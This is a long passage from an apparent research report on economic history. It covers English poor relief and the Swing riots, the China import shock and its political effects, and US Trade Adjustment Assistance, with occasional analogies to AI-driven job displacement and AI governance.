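The labourers who rioted in 1830 already lived under the most generous system of public relief in Europe. The Old Poor Law of 1601 required every parish to support its own poor. Parish overseers collected a property tax called the poor rate and distributed the proceeds. Under a law of 1662, each person had one parish of settlement that was responsible for their relief, and other parishes could send newcomers back if they seemed likely to need help. After 1795, parishes could remove only newcomers who applied for relief.

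Most recipients of poor relief in the seventeenth century were old people, orphans and widows with children. From the late eighteenth century, parishes in the south and east increasingly paid men of working age, in three main ways. In 1795, when bread was very expensive, magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire adopted a scale that guaranteed each household a minimum weekly income, whether or not its head had a job. The minimum rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. Many parishes used such scales when prices were high and dropped them afterwards. Parishes also commonly paid a small weekly sum to labourers with four or more young children. Finally, they paid farm workers who had no work in winter.

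Boyer reports that spending on relief rose from 1 percent of national output in 1748–50 to a peak of 2.7 percent in 1818–20. In the 1780s England spent about 7.5 times as much per head on relief as France. In the southern grain counties, 15 to 23 percent of the population received relief in 1802–03, compared with less than 10 percent in the north. The system's reach was impressive for its time, and labourers had a legal right to its support.

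But some of the money benefited the farmers who employed the labourers. These farmers dominated most rural parish meetings because large property owners had more votes, while shopkeepers, craftsmen and small family farmers who hired nobody also had to pay the poor rate. Boyer argues that the farmers used this power to shift part of their wage bill onto their neighbours. Suppose a parish's farmers need 30 men at harvest but only 18 in winter. Keeping the other 12 on for 20 weeks at nine shillings a week would cost 108 pounds. If the farmers lay them off and the parish gives each man six shillings a week, relief costs 72 pounds. Farmers who pay half the poor rate pay only 36 pounds of that, and the men are still in the village at harvest.

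Poor relief made threshing machines cheaper for the farmers who bought them. A farmer with a machine could lay off more men in winter, and neighbours who gained nothing from the machine helped to support those men. Unemployment benefits could likewise make AI cheaper for firms that replace their staff with it, if those firms pay little of the cost of the benefits.

### Whether relief kept the peace

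Supporters of the Poor Law had long argued that it prevented disorder. In 1797 the social investigator Frederick Eden applied the argument to machines, which he thought enriched the country but threw industrious people out of work. He believed that relief should ease their hardship so that the country could keep the machines, an early version of the modern case for compensating displaced workers.

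Greif and Iyigun used records from 39 English counties to test the link between poor relief and order. They measured local taxes or relief spending per head at six dates between 1685 and 1815, and counted the food riots in each county until the next date (or until 1830 for the last). Relief one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average county and a distinctly generous one, was associated with about half as many food riots. Relief seems to have affected whether a county had riots at all, but not how many it had once they began.

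The effect disappeared in the early nineteenth century. From 1816 to 1830, the last period studied, counties that spent more on poor relief had more food riots. When Greif and Iyigun dropped that period, relief again reduced riots. When they kept it and allowed for national changes from one period to the next, they found no significant effect.

The evidence for the earlier period is fairly good but not conclusive. The result also appears in a second catalogue of riots. To test whether relief was the cause, Greif and Iyigun used the effects of the Black Death and the amount of usable land to predict which counties would be generous, but they report that neither predicted it strongly. More generous counties also had more protests over land and enclosure. Greif and Iyigun expected relief to affect these protests less, but a positive link suggests that generous counties differed in ways the data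 do not capture.

Greif and Iyigun give two main reasons for the change. One comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that relief encouraged poor families to have more children, which would eventually lower wages and increase poverty. The county data partly support him. Higher relief went with slower population growth for most of the eighteenth century and with faster growth by the early nineteenth. But in 1815 the population of a distinctly generous county grew only about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than that of an average county. That would add about 6 percent over fifteen years, and most of the extra people would still be children in 1830. An increase that small and recent could hardly have cancelled an effect that had once halved the number of riots.

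The second reason is that the authorities stopped using poor relief to keep order. A parliamentary committee complained in 1817 that relief weakened the will to work and created the misery it was meant to ease. Spending fits this explanation poorly, since it peaked after the committee reported and stayed high until 1834. Officials may have attached harsher conditions to the money, but they had not yet withdrawn it.

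Boyer's account of the farmers explains this better. By 1815 relief in the grain counties had become part of the wage system. Spending was highest where winter unemployment was worst, often in places where farmers had bought machines. High relief had therefore become a sign of hardship, so a simple comparison of counties could make relief look harmful even if it still helped. Some labourers may also have come to resent relief itself, which would explain why they drove out the overseers in 1830.

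The finding for 1816 to 1830 also depends on a single comparison of 39 counties. It covers only food riots, so it cannot show whether relief restrained labourers who were angry about machines or wages. Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to separate discontent with the Poor Law from the effect of the machines. The Swing riots might have been worse without relief.

Relief may also have encouraged invention. Greif and Iyigun argue that people invest less in inventions when they expect violent resistance. In *Social Organizations, Violence & Modern Growth* (2013), a short companion paper, they report that counties with more relief had both fewer food riots and more patents, as Eden would have predicted. But the reason may be that inventive counties could better afford relief.

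### What the riots did to government

In 1830 at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Many seats belonged to small market towns or villages, which a local landowner often controlled, while most large industrial cities had no seats. The Whigs, one of the two main factions in Parliament, wanted to give seats to the cities and votes to middle-class property owners. The Tories opposed this. A Whig government under Earl Grey took office in November 1830, as the Swing riots peaked. Its reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons the following March by 302 to 301. Grey then called an election that became, in effect, a referendum on the bill.

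Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether the riots influenced that election. Their theory is that people in power who fear a revolution extend the vote because it is hard to take back, whereas a promise of better treatment is not credible because they can break it once the danger has passed. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the results of the 1831 election with earlier ones. Between 1830 and 1831 the average share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9 to 56.6 percent, and it rose more in constituencies with more riots nearby.

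Aidt and Franck's baseline estimates give reformers about half a percentage point more for each nearby riot. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which would account for about a third of the rise, although Aidt and Franck put the share at about half. They also used travel time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where they place the first riots, to predict where unrest would spread along the roads, and this method gives effects large enough to explain the whole rise. The estimates vary widely, and distance from Sevenoaks could be related to other influences on votes, such as contact with London, although the researchers allowed for that. They also confirmed that the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

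In an earlier draft, Aidt and Franck found that nearby Swing riots had no effect on how members of Parliament voted in March 1831, but that peaceful meetings and petitions in the members' home counties did. It appears that violence influenced frightened voters, while politicians already in office responded to orderly protest.

The House of Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831 despite the election, and Grey offered to resign in May 1832 when the Lords still would not give way. Protests followed across the industrial Midlands and north, some supported by middle-class reform societies. The king promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tories in the Lords then let it through. Grey said of his purpose, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

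The labourers' riots helped to win the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave seats to the large industrial cities and raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of the population to 4–6 percent. The new voters were mostly middle-class householders and better-off tenants, and farm labourers did not get the vote. The riots also helped to persuade the government to appoint a commission on the Poor Law in 1832, and its report led to the deep cut in the labourers' relief in 1834.

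Parliament also passed the Factory Act of 1833, which barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited the hours of older children. Earlier laws on mill children had relied on local magistrates, who seldom enforced them. The new act set up a small national inspectorate, and Knowable Magazine describes the act as arguably one of the world's first enforceable limits on child labour in factories. The Swing riots probably had little to do with it, since the campaign for shorter hours came from the northern textile towns. But the act shows that a government can build new capacity to regulate within three years of a major rising. It regulated working conditions, and Parliament did nothing to slow the spread of the machines.

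### Why the state held

Repression was the state's quickest response. Troops ended the Luddite attacks and the Swing riots, and no major party took the rioters' side because Whigs and Tories both supported using force to defend property. But force had limits. The Swing rioters overwhelmed local militia, and some respectable men refused to serve as special constables. Hangings in 1813 and killings in 1819 did not prevent a larger rising in 1830. In Greif and Iyigun's county data, spending on law enforcement had no clear effect on food riots, though they had to treat missing figures as zero.

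Poor relief probably did more to prevent unrest than to end it, and it had the least effect when machines were spreading fastest. It may still have kept hungry families from joining the riots in the south, but no comparison has shown this.

Reform cannot explain the end of the Swing riots, most of which were over by the spring of 1831, a year before the act passed. Many wealthy people feared that farm labourers and city workers would rise together under radical leaders. Reform probably kept the middle class from joining the workers, because it gave shopkeepers and manufacturers a reason to support the existing order. Aidt and Franck show that fear of unrest helped to bring about reform, but not that reform prevented a revolution.

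Jobs in the growing towns also helped, because they allowed some labourers to leave instead of rioting. The state did not plan this migration, and it might not be possible in an AI transition that affected many kinds of work at once.

England's record on governability was mixed. The state restored public order, and its capacity grew with the factory inspectorate, but consent widened only among those who gained the vote. The labourers who had lost their winter work could not vote before or after 1832, so their anger affected elections only by frightening voters. Most workers who lose their jobs in democracies today can vote against the government.

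## Chinese imports and the American political backlash after 2000

The American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition after 2000 could vote, unlike the Swing rioters. Because the timing of the losses and the industries affected are known, economists have used import statistics to link the losses to election results. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, had likened the AI boom to this episode.

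In 2000 the United States gave China permanent normal trade relations, which ended an annual review that could have raised tariffs on Chinese goods. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, and its exports grew 30 percent a year from 2001 to 2006, according to Fortune. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) reports that China's share of American manufacturing imports rose from 10.9 percent in 2001 to 23.1 percent in 2011. Shoppers paid less for clothes and televisions, while American makers of textiles, furniture and home electronics lost much of their market. Economists call the damage to these industries and their towns the China shock.

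### Comparing towns with different industries

A national fall in factory employment could have many causes, including automation and the recession of 2001. To separate out the effect of Chinese imports, the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets in a 2013 paper. They divided the country into commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work, and tested whether zones that made the goods China was selling did worse than zones that made other things.

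*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) calculates a zone's exposure by adding up a figure for each industry. That figure is the growth in Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007, divided by the size of the American market for the industry's goods in 1991 and multiplied by the industry's share of the zone's jobs in 2000. If a tenth of a zone's jobs are in furniture, and Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 30 percent of the American market, the zone's exposure is 3 percentage points. If a tenth of another zone's jobs are in meat packing, and Chinese imports grow by 1 percent of that market, its exposure is 0.1 points, although both zones depend equally on factories.

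Imports can also rise because American demand is booming or because American producers are failing for unrelated reasons. To isolate the part of the increase caused by changes in China, the researchers used China's sales of the same goods to other rich countries. If Chinese furniture sales jumped in Europe as well as in the United States, the cause probably lay in China. The method could still mislead if an industry declined in all rich countries for a shared reason, such as a new technology.

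These comparisons measure how much worse an exposed zone did than a less exposed one, so they leave out anything that affected every zone equally, such as cheaper clothes. To estimate national job losses from these local differences, researchers have to assume something about the unexposed zones, usually that trade with China left their employment unchanged.

### How many jobs were lost

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that if China's share of the American market had stopped growing after 1999, industries in direct competition with Chinese goods would have lost 560,000 fewer jobs by 2011. That is about a tenth of the 5.8 million factory jobs that disappeared over those years. Shrinking industries also buy less from their suppliers, and counting the jobs lost there raises the total to 985,000 in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy. Laid-off workers spend less in local shops,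 and an estimate based on commuting zones that includes this effect reaches 2.4 million. The researchers had expected other local employers to hire many of the displaced workers, but found no reliable sign of it.

Other published figures are harder to reconcile. In Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson attribute the loss of 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs between 2000 and 2007 to China, and call this about a quarter of the decline. But factory employment fell by only 3.2 million in those years, a quarter of which is 800,000. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects* puts the share at 59.3 percent for 2001 to 2019. The largest estimates come from comparing places, so they depend most on the assumption about unexposed zones.

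### Places recovered and workers did not

Most economists had expected displaced workers to move to places with more jobs, so that the damage would soon spread thinly across the country. Imports from China levelled off around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that exposed areas still had lower incomes and a smaller share of people in work in 2019. According to the Brookings summary (2021), these areas also had larger increases in child poverty and in deaths related to drugs and alcohol. Few people left, and those who did were mostly immigrants or younger adults. Federal aid for workers displaced by trade had a "vanishingly small" effect on incomes there.

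*Places versus people* uses payroll records that follow individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019, which show separately what happened to a town and what happened to the people who had worked there. In a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average, about one factory job in seven had gone by 2019, and the factories did not come back. But by 2013 other employers had added enough jobs to make up for the lost ones, and from then on total employment grew faster than in less exposed zones.

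The new jobs went mostly to people other than the original factory workers. Equitable Growth describes them as disproportionately young people entering work, immigrants, US-born Hispanics, women and college graduates. The work was in shops, restaurants, schools and doctors' offices, and about two-thirds of the growth was in jobs that paid in the bottom third of the national range. Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with smaller pay rises than similar workers elsewhere. Some stopped working, and few switched to the growing industries. The original workers also became less likely to move away. Employment fell most sharply among the lowest-paid third, while the best-paid third had almost caught up by 2019.

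A grant that compensated a town hurt by Chinese imports by attracting new employers might have improved its employment figures while mostly helping people who had lost nothing. The policy would look successful for the town as a whole but could still fail to restore the incomes of displaced workers.

### Economists who think the losses are overstated

Scholars largely agree that Chinese imports eliminated factory jobs before 2010, according to *The China Shock*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS. They disagree about the net effect once jobs gained elsewhere are included.

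*The myth of the China shock* (2026), by Michael Strain, director of economic policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, makes the broadest case for scepticism. Strain notes that about 425,000 manufacturing workers left their employers in a typical month between 2000 and 2007. By comparison, the 2.4 million job losses attributed to Chinese imports over twelve years average about 17,000 a month. But the 425,000 includes people who quit or retired, and employers usually fill those positions again, whereas the jobs that went to China did not reopen.

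Strain also points out that manufacturing's share of employment had been falling smoothly since the early 1950s, with no obvious break around 2001. But the number of factory jobs was 17.0 million in 1991 and 17.1 million in 2000, then fell to 13.9 million by 2007. The share fell during the 1990s because other employment was growing fast. After 2000 other employment grew slowly, and the share kept falling only because factories were shedding workers. His best evidence is a 2019 paper by Robert Feenstra and colleagues, who estimated that import competition from China eliminated 1.9 million jobs between 1991 and 2011, but that growing American exports created about as many.

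*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) found that many jobs moved from manufacturing to services on the West Coast and in large cities, but few did in much of the Midwest and South. It attributed about 40 percent of the manufacturing job loss to establishments that stayed open but changed their main activity, for example from production to research or wholesale. An opinion piece from the Archbridge Institute cites a study of supply chains in which cheaper Chinese components slightly raised total employment.

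If these estimates are right, the national loss was small or even zero, but the local losses remain, because a new research job in Seattle does little for a furniture worker in North Carolina. Another objection is more relevant to the politics. According to a critique published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), one set of the original estimates implies that a more exposed zone lost about one manufacturing worker in 22 to the shock, or four to five people for every thousand of working age. That is too few people to produce a national backlash by themselves, so either the anger spread well beyond those who lost their jobs, or something else caused most of it.

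### The effect on American elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, applied the same measure of exposure to elections from 2000 to 2016. Congressional districts cut across commuting zones, so they split the country into 3,772 pieces, each within one county and one district, and gave each piece its zone's exposure. They then compared districts at the 75th percentile of exposure with districts at the 25th, controlling for region, population, initial industries and earlier voting.

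Between 2002 and 2010, turnout rose 2.6 percentage points more in districts more exposed to Chinese imports than in less exposed ones, and the chance of electing a Republican to the House of Representatives rose 12 points more. The Republican share of the vote did not rise overall. It seems to have risen in competitive districts, where a few points decide the seat, and fallen in safe ones, although both estimates are imprecise. Most of the Republicans who won were on the party's right. By 2016, the more exposed districts were 13 points more likely to elect a conservative Republican, mostly in place of a moderate Democrat.

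The response to the same economic loss also differed with a county's racial makeup. The gains for conservative Republicans came in white-majority counties. In the other counties, liberal Democrats became 21 percentage points more likely to win, largely at the expense of moderate Democrats.

The effect was smaller in presidential elections, where more exposed counties moved about one point further towards the Republican candidate between 2000 and 2016. Trump won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan by less than a point each. In a separate note, Autor and his co-authors calculated that a China shock half as large would have given all three states, and the presidency, to Hillary Clinton. The calculation holds everything else constant, including who ran. Any other influence worth half a point was equally decisive in a contest that close.

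These estimates are also less certain than those of job losses. The presidential result and the gain for conservative Republicans fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce effects that large in roughly one case out of twelve or more. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". They also report that Yi Che and colleagues found exposed counties moving towards the Democrats in congressional elections between 2002 and 2010. Job losses seem to have made voters in exposed places more volatile before making them more Republican.

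### Import exposure and the Brexit vote

Britain is a partial check, because its voters faced the same Chinese imports but had different parties. In *Global Competition and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig (2018) studied the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They measured how much Chinese imports grew between 1990 and 2007 in 167 regions of Great Britain, weighted by what each region made in 1989. They used Chinese exports to the United States to isolate the growth caused by changes in China rather than in Britain.

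In a summary of their study, Colantone and Stanig report that support for Leave was two percentage points higher for each standard deviation of import exposure. They compare two Welsh regions, Cardiff, where exposure was low, and the Gwent Valleys, a former mining and steel district where it was high. Even in this favourable example, the difference in exposure accounts for only 4.5 points of the 16-point gap between the regions' Leave votes. Leicester, the most exposed region of all, narrowly voted to remain.

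They also used a survey of 31,409 people taken just before the referendum. Import exposure raised support for Leave by about the same amount among service workers, whose jobs Chinese goods did not threaten, as among others. People seem to have based their choice on how their region as a whole was doing. This would answer the AEI objection, since an entire region can vote differently after a few people in every thousand lose their jobs.

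Colantone and Stanig attribute the Leave vote to globalisation "in the absence of effective compensation of its losers". They inferred the role of compensation, because they did not compare regions that received more help with regions that received less. Cuts in British benefits after 2010 are another possible cause of the vote.

### Culture, immigration and the financial crisis

The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart offer the main rival explanation, which is cultural. They argue that populist parties draw on older and less educated voters who resent decades of liberal change on issues such as race, religion and sexuality. The trade studies cannot refute this, because they compare regions, and a cultural trend that affected every region equally would not show up. American politics had also been polarising since the late 1970s, long before the import surge. But a uniform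 trend cannot explain why places that had made furniture or textiles moved further right than otherwise similar places.

Culture may also explain the form the anger took. Autor and colleagues draw on economic models in which losing income leads people to identify more strongly with an ethnic or national group, and politicians then exploit the division. This fits the opposite responses of white and minority areas, although Autor and colleagues say they cannot distinguish this explanation from competition for public money.

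The effects of immigration are harder to separate from those of imports in the United States than in Britain. Immigrants moved into exposed American labour markets in large numbers after 2010, as the original factory workers were ageing and their prospects were shrinking, and older workers could easily have blamed the newcomers. However, the exposed districts began to elect more Republicans in 2010, so most of this migration came too late to have started the change. In Britain, Colantone and Stanig found no link between a region's Leave vote and its total number of immigrants, but they did find one with immigrants from the countries that had recently joined the EU. Their survey also suggests that import exposure made people more hostile to immigration, so voters who gave immigration as their reason for choosing Leave may have been influenced by economic conditions.

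The timing of the 2008 financial crisis is a more serious problem. Import exposure had almost no effect on which party won House seats until 2010, two years after the crash, when the conservative Tea Party movement helped elect many Republicans to Congress. The crisis may also have hurt some exposed industries more than others, since people buy less furniture when they buy fewer houses.

Two findings suggest that the financial crisis was not the whole cause. Between 2004 and 2012, the share of cable news viewing that went to Fox News, the conservative channel, grew about five points more in highly exposed areas, and four-fifths of the full effect of exposure had appeared by November 2008. Research on past financial crises also finds that the polarisation they cause in legislatures fades, whereas the effect of import exposure lasted until at least 2016. The crisis may have determined when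 voters in exposed places turned against moderates, much as a bad harvest set off the Swing riots in districts that already had threshing machines.

### From votes to trade rules

The last link, from angry voters to changed rules, has the least direct evidence because the country had only one president and one trade policy at a time. Votes in Congress are an exception, since researchers can compare them across hundreds of districts. James Feigenbaum and Andy Hall, the political economist who now writes about AI backlash, found in 2015 that members from districts more exposed to Chinese imports voted more often for protectionist trade bills, while their votes on other subjects did not change systematically. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive ones. Legislators thus responded to their districts' losses by changing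 their votes on trade, even before exposure changed which party won.

Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership on 23 January 2017, three days after taking office. Twelve Pacific countries had signed the trade agreement the year before, but Congress had never ratified it. By then it was unpopular in both parties, and Clinton had opposed it too. In a 2016 poll cited by Autor and colleagues, 53 percent of voters who leaned Republican and 34 percent of those who leaned Democratic called free-trade agreements bad for the country. The China shock probably contributed to that mood, but nobody has measured how much. China was not a member of the partnership, and American officials had promoted it partly as a way to write the region's trade rules before China did, so anger over Chinese imports may have helped to end an agreement meant to limit Chinese influence.

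Starting in 2018, Trump imposed tariffs on steel, aluminium and most Chinese goods. These tariffs are the best-studied part of the backlash, because researchers can compare regions that made the protected goods with regions that did not. Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) found in *Help for the Heartland?* that the tariffs had not raised employment or earnings in the protected regions by 2023. Retaliation by other countries reduced farm employment for a time, and federal subsidies made up part of the loss.

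The tariffs nevertheless won votes. The 2024 version of *Help for the Heartland?* reported that people in protected regions became less likely to call themselves Democrats and more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. Voters apparently rewarded the government for taking their side, whether or not the jobs returned. A government facing anger about AI could likewise win votes with a conspicuous ban that protected few workers.

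President Biden kept most of the tariffs and raised some, so the policy continued under both parties. In April 2025 Trump went much further, declaring a national emergency over the trade deficit and using a 1977 emergency-powers law to tax imports from nearly every country, mostly at 10 percent or more. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not authorise tariffs, and he turned to other statutes. The 2025 tariffs are the clearest case of a president using emergency powers to replace trade rules that Congress and treaties had set. They are also the case with the most speculative link to the factory closures of twenty years earlier, because Trump had argued for tariffs since the 1980s and by 2025 officials had newer worries about Chinese industry. *China Shock 2.0* (2025), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes another surge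 of cheap Chinese exports that is disrupting manufacturers in rich and poor countries.

The WTO's appeals body shows how a rule can fail without anyone repealing it. Its seven judges gave the final ruling when one government accused another of breaking trade rules, with three judges hearing each case. Appointing a new judge required the consent of every member country. From 2017 the United States blocked all appointments, and in December 2019 the body was left with too few judges to hear a case. A government that loses a dispute can now keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed on a substitute among themselves.

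Voter anger only partly explains the lapse of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. The Obama administration had already blocked the reappointment of one of its judges in 2016, and the Biden administration kept up Trump's veto on appointments. Officials in all three administrations objected that the judges had exceeded their powers, particularly in rulings that restricted American duties on unfairly cheap imports. Few voters had heard of the body, so the backlash against trade probably mattered mainly because it allowed politicians to let the body lapse without losing support.

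Trade rules stopped governments from protecting workers, so workers who wanted protection had a reason to oppose them. Most AI rules instead restrict companies, and people who lose jobs to AI would have more reason to demand such rules than to repeal them. International AI agreements are more vulnerable to political backlash. A treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems would, like the WTO, bind national governments and depend on inspectors or judges whom few voters know, and a single large country could disable it by blocking their appointment.

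## Trade Adjustment Assistance in the United States, 1962 to 2022

In 1962, forty years before the surge of Chinese imports, the United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to keep losses from trade from turning into opposition to it. The programme offered retraining and extended benefits to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It was the longest-running American attempt to pay the kind of compensation Kaldor thought possible.

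Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, traces the idea of trade adjustment assistance to David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, who proposed it to a presidential commission on trade in 1954. The commission rejected it 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy, then a new senator, soon introduced a bill with a similar plan, and his support for the idea helped him win the backing of organised labour in the 1960 presidential election. In 1962 Kennedy asked Congress for the power to cut tariffs. Unions would accept the cuts, and in return the government would help workers harmed by them. Kennedy told Congress that "the accent is on 'adjustment' more than 'assistance'", meaning that the aim was to move people into new work.

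### How a worker applied

Workers could not apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance individually. A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state agency had to petition the Department of Labor on behalf of everyone who had lost a job at a plant. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found that groups of workers filed 38 percent of petitions between 1974 and 2016, employers 36 percent, and unions and state agencies 13 percent each.

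An investigator in Washington then decided whether foreign competition had caused the job losses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987) describes the rules of the 1980s. The firm had to be shedding workers, its sales or output had to be falling, and competing imports had to have "contributed importantly" to the fall. The Labor Department wanted proof that the firm's customers had switched to imports within the past two years. Investigators could subpoena company records and usually decided within 60 days. Even with this evidence, some investigators approved far more petitions than others who handled similar cases. Proving that a particular person lost a job because of AI would be harder still, because there is no equivalent of customs records for the tasks that software takes over.

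An approval covered everyone who lost a job at the plant from a year before the petition until two years after the decision. The state then had to get a list of names from the employer and write to the workers, who had to report to a job centre before a deadline. Brookings' *Displaced workers need more than what economists are suggesting* reports that the list was often hard to get and that the letters were often full of technical language.

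Ordinary unemployment insurance usually lasts 26 weeks. Under its final rules, TAA extended the same weekly payment to as many as 130 weeks in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). To keep receiving it, workers generally had to be in approved training, which the programme also paid for. From 2001 to 2016, a typical recipient got about $15,000 a year in income support and $7,500 towards training. Later versions added a tax credit for health insurance, and workers over 50 could instead take a lower-paid job and receive a wage supplement.

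### Sixty years of expansion and cuts

In the first six years, 26 groups applied and none succeeded. Workers had to show that imports were the major cause of their job loss and that a trade agreement had caused the imports. Congress had tightened this test during negotiations, and the tariff commission applied it even more strictly. The White House did little about it. The first approvals came in November 1969.

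Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, when it wanted to give the president new authority to negotiate trade deals. It also raised the payments and set a 60-day limit for decisions. The government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. GAO's *Worker Adjustment Assistance Under the Trade Act of 1974* (1978), a federal audit of the programme in New England, found that payments were usually late and often wrong and that workers rarely used the employment services. James Dorn, in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the programme a government failure. He wrote that workers in heavily unionised industries had used it mostly as extra income during temporary layoffs, so the money paid for little adjustment.

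In 1981 President Reagan persuaded Congress to reduce the payments, and his administration judged petitions much more harshly. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. Applications fell too, perhaps because many workers thought the programme no longer existed. By 1986 the programme was certifying 93,000 workers a year, but only 7,000 to 8,000 a year were getting training. By March 1987 officials had spent $18 million of the $26 million training budget, and the Department of Labor was delaying or rejecting the states' training plans.

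Later expansions again came with trade deals or crises. After the 1993 North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), Congress extended coverage to workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002, after China joined the World Trade Organization, Congress added workers at supplier firms. Service workers could not qualify until 2009, when Congress included them in its response to the financial crisis. In the 2010 fiscal year the government certified about 280,000 workers, the most since 1980.

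Congress last renewed the programme in 2015, with an expiry date. Service workers lost their eligibility again in July 2021, and a year later the Department of Labor had to stop approving petitions. The House of Representatives twice passed bills to renew the programme, but neither renewal became law. By September 2023 only 3,110 people were still receiving help, according to *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), a fact sheet from the USW, the steelworkers' union whose president had first proposed the idea.

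The original bargain helps explain when TAA lapsed. Congress had historically renewed it together with measures that expanded trade, because supporters of trade deals needed the votes of members who wanted help for workers. After 2016, partly because of the anger that TAA was meant to prevent, neither party was pressing for new trade deals, so those members could no longer exchange their votes for its renewal.

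### How many displaced workers it reached

Between 2004 and 2006, when Chinese imports were rising fastest, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Leibenluft compares these figures with Autor, Dorn and Hanson's estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as two million jobs. Spread over the seven years to 2007, that is about 290,000 jobs a year, so certified petitions would have covered about 45 percent of them. But D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, found that only about half of the workers entitled to help received any significant amount, which implies that the programme reached fewer than a quarter of the workers who lost jobs.

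This figure is rough and could be too low or too high. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that 985,000 factory jobs were lost over twelve years, or about 80,000 a year, which is fewer than the programme covered. But TAA also served people who had lost work to imports from other countries, so it reached a smaller share of those hurt by Chinese competition than this comparison implies. It offered nothing to shop assistants who lost their jobs because laid-off neighbours had stopped spending. It also did little for towns. A fund for places that lost jobs because of NAFTA received less than $45 million and took more than three years to start paying.

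Some eligible workers did not need the help. D'Amico and Schochet found that those who took no significant services worked and earned about as much as similar unemployed people over the next two years. Others missed a deadline or were not ready to decide on a new career. The Brookings commentary describes a man who sold his belongings, including his classic cars, before he accepted that he had to go back to school. Hyman cites research by Autor and colleagues finding that workers hurt by imports turned mainly to disability benefits, which do not require proof that foreign competition cost them the job.

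### A loss of $53,802 or a gain of $50,000

Mathematica, a research firm, evaluated the programme in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s and found little or no benefit to earnings. Its largest study, done with Social Policy Research Associates for the Department of Labor, had a worse result. According to D'Amico and Schochet's synthesis, the researchers took workers from certified petitions in 25 states, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. They matched each participant with unemployed people of similar age, education, past pay and local job market who were not entitled to TAA, and followed both groups for up to four years.

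About 66 percent of participants got some training, compared with 27 percent of the matched group. Participants earned much less in the first two years because they were studying. By the fourth year they earned either $3,300 less than the comparison group or about the same, depending on the comparison. Adding up four years of wages, benefits and costs, the researchers estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. Participants bore about half of it, $26,837 each, because their benefits did not make up for their lost wages. *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Muhlhausen 2013), a Heritage Foundation paper, cited the study as proof that the programme was ineffective and costly.

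Hyman's study reached a much more favourable result. It compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. The department assigned petitions mainly by who had time, so which investigator a group of workers got was nearly random after adjusting for industry. Suppose workers with lenient investigators are 30 percentage points more likely to win approval than those with strict ones, and later earn $15,000 more over ten years. The approvals must account for the difference, so each one raises a worker's ten-year earnings by about $50,000 (15,000 ÷ 0.3).

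Hyman linked petitions to payroll records from 24 states and the District of Columbia, covering about 300,000 workers. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions had failed. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and one-third from higher pay. The yearly advantage shrank to zero by the tenth year. He estimates society's return on the money at between 0 and 9.1 percent a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund the program harm the economy.

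The length of the follow-up explains only part of the disagreement. D'Amico and Schochet warn that their four-year follow-up may be too short to judge training that lasts two years. But the workers in Hyman's study moved ahead of their comparison group soon after training ended, when those in Mathematica's study were still behind or only level.

The recession probably matters more. About half of the trainees in the Mathematica study finished their courses after the worst downturn since the 1930s had begun, while many in the comparison group had found jobs before it began. Hyman's records run from 1990 to 2011, so most of the workers he studied retrained when the economy was stronger.

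The choice of comparison group also affected the results. A laid-off worker who finds a job in two months never needs extended benefits, so people who join TAA tend to be struggling to find work. Comparing them with all unemployed claimants makes the programme look worse than it is. The Mathematica researchers therefore also compared participants with people who had used up their ordinary benefits, and in that comparison participants were level by the fourth year. Hyman's method avoids the problem because workers did not choose their investigator.

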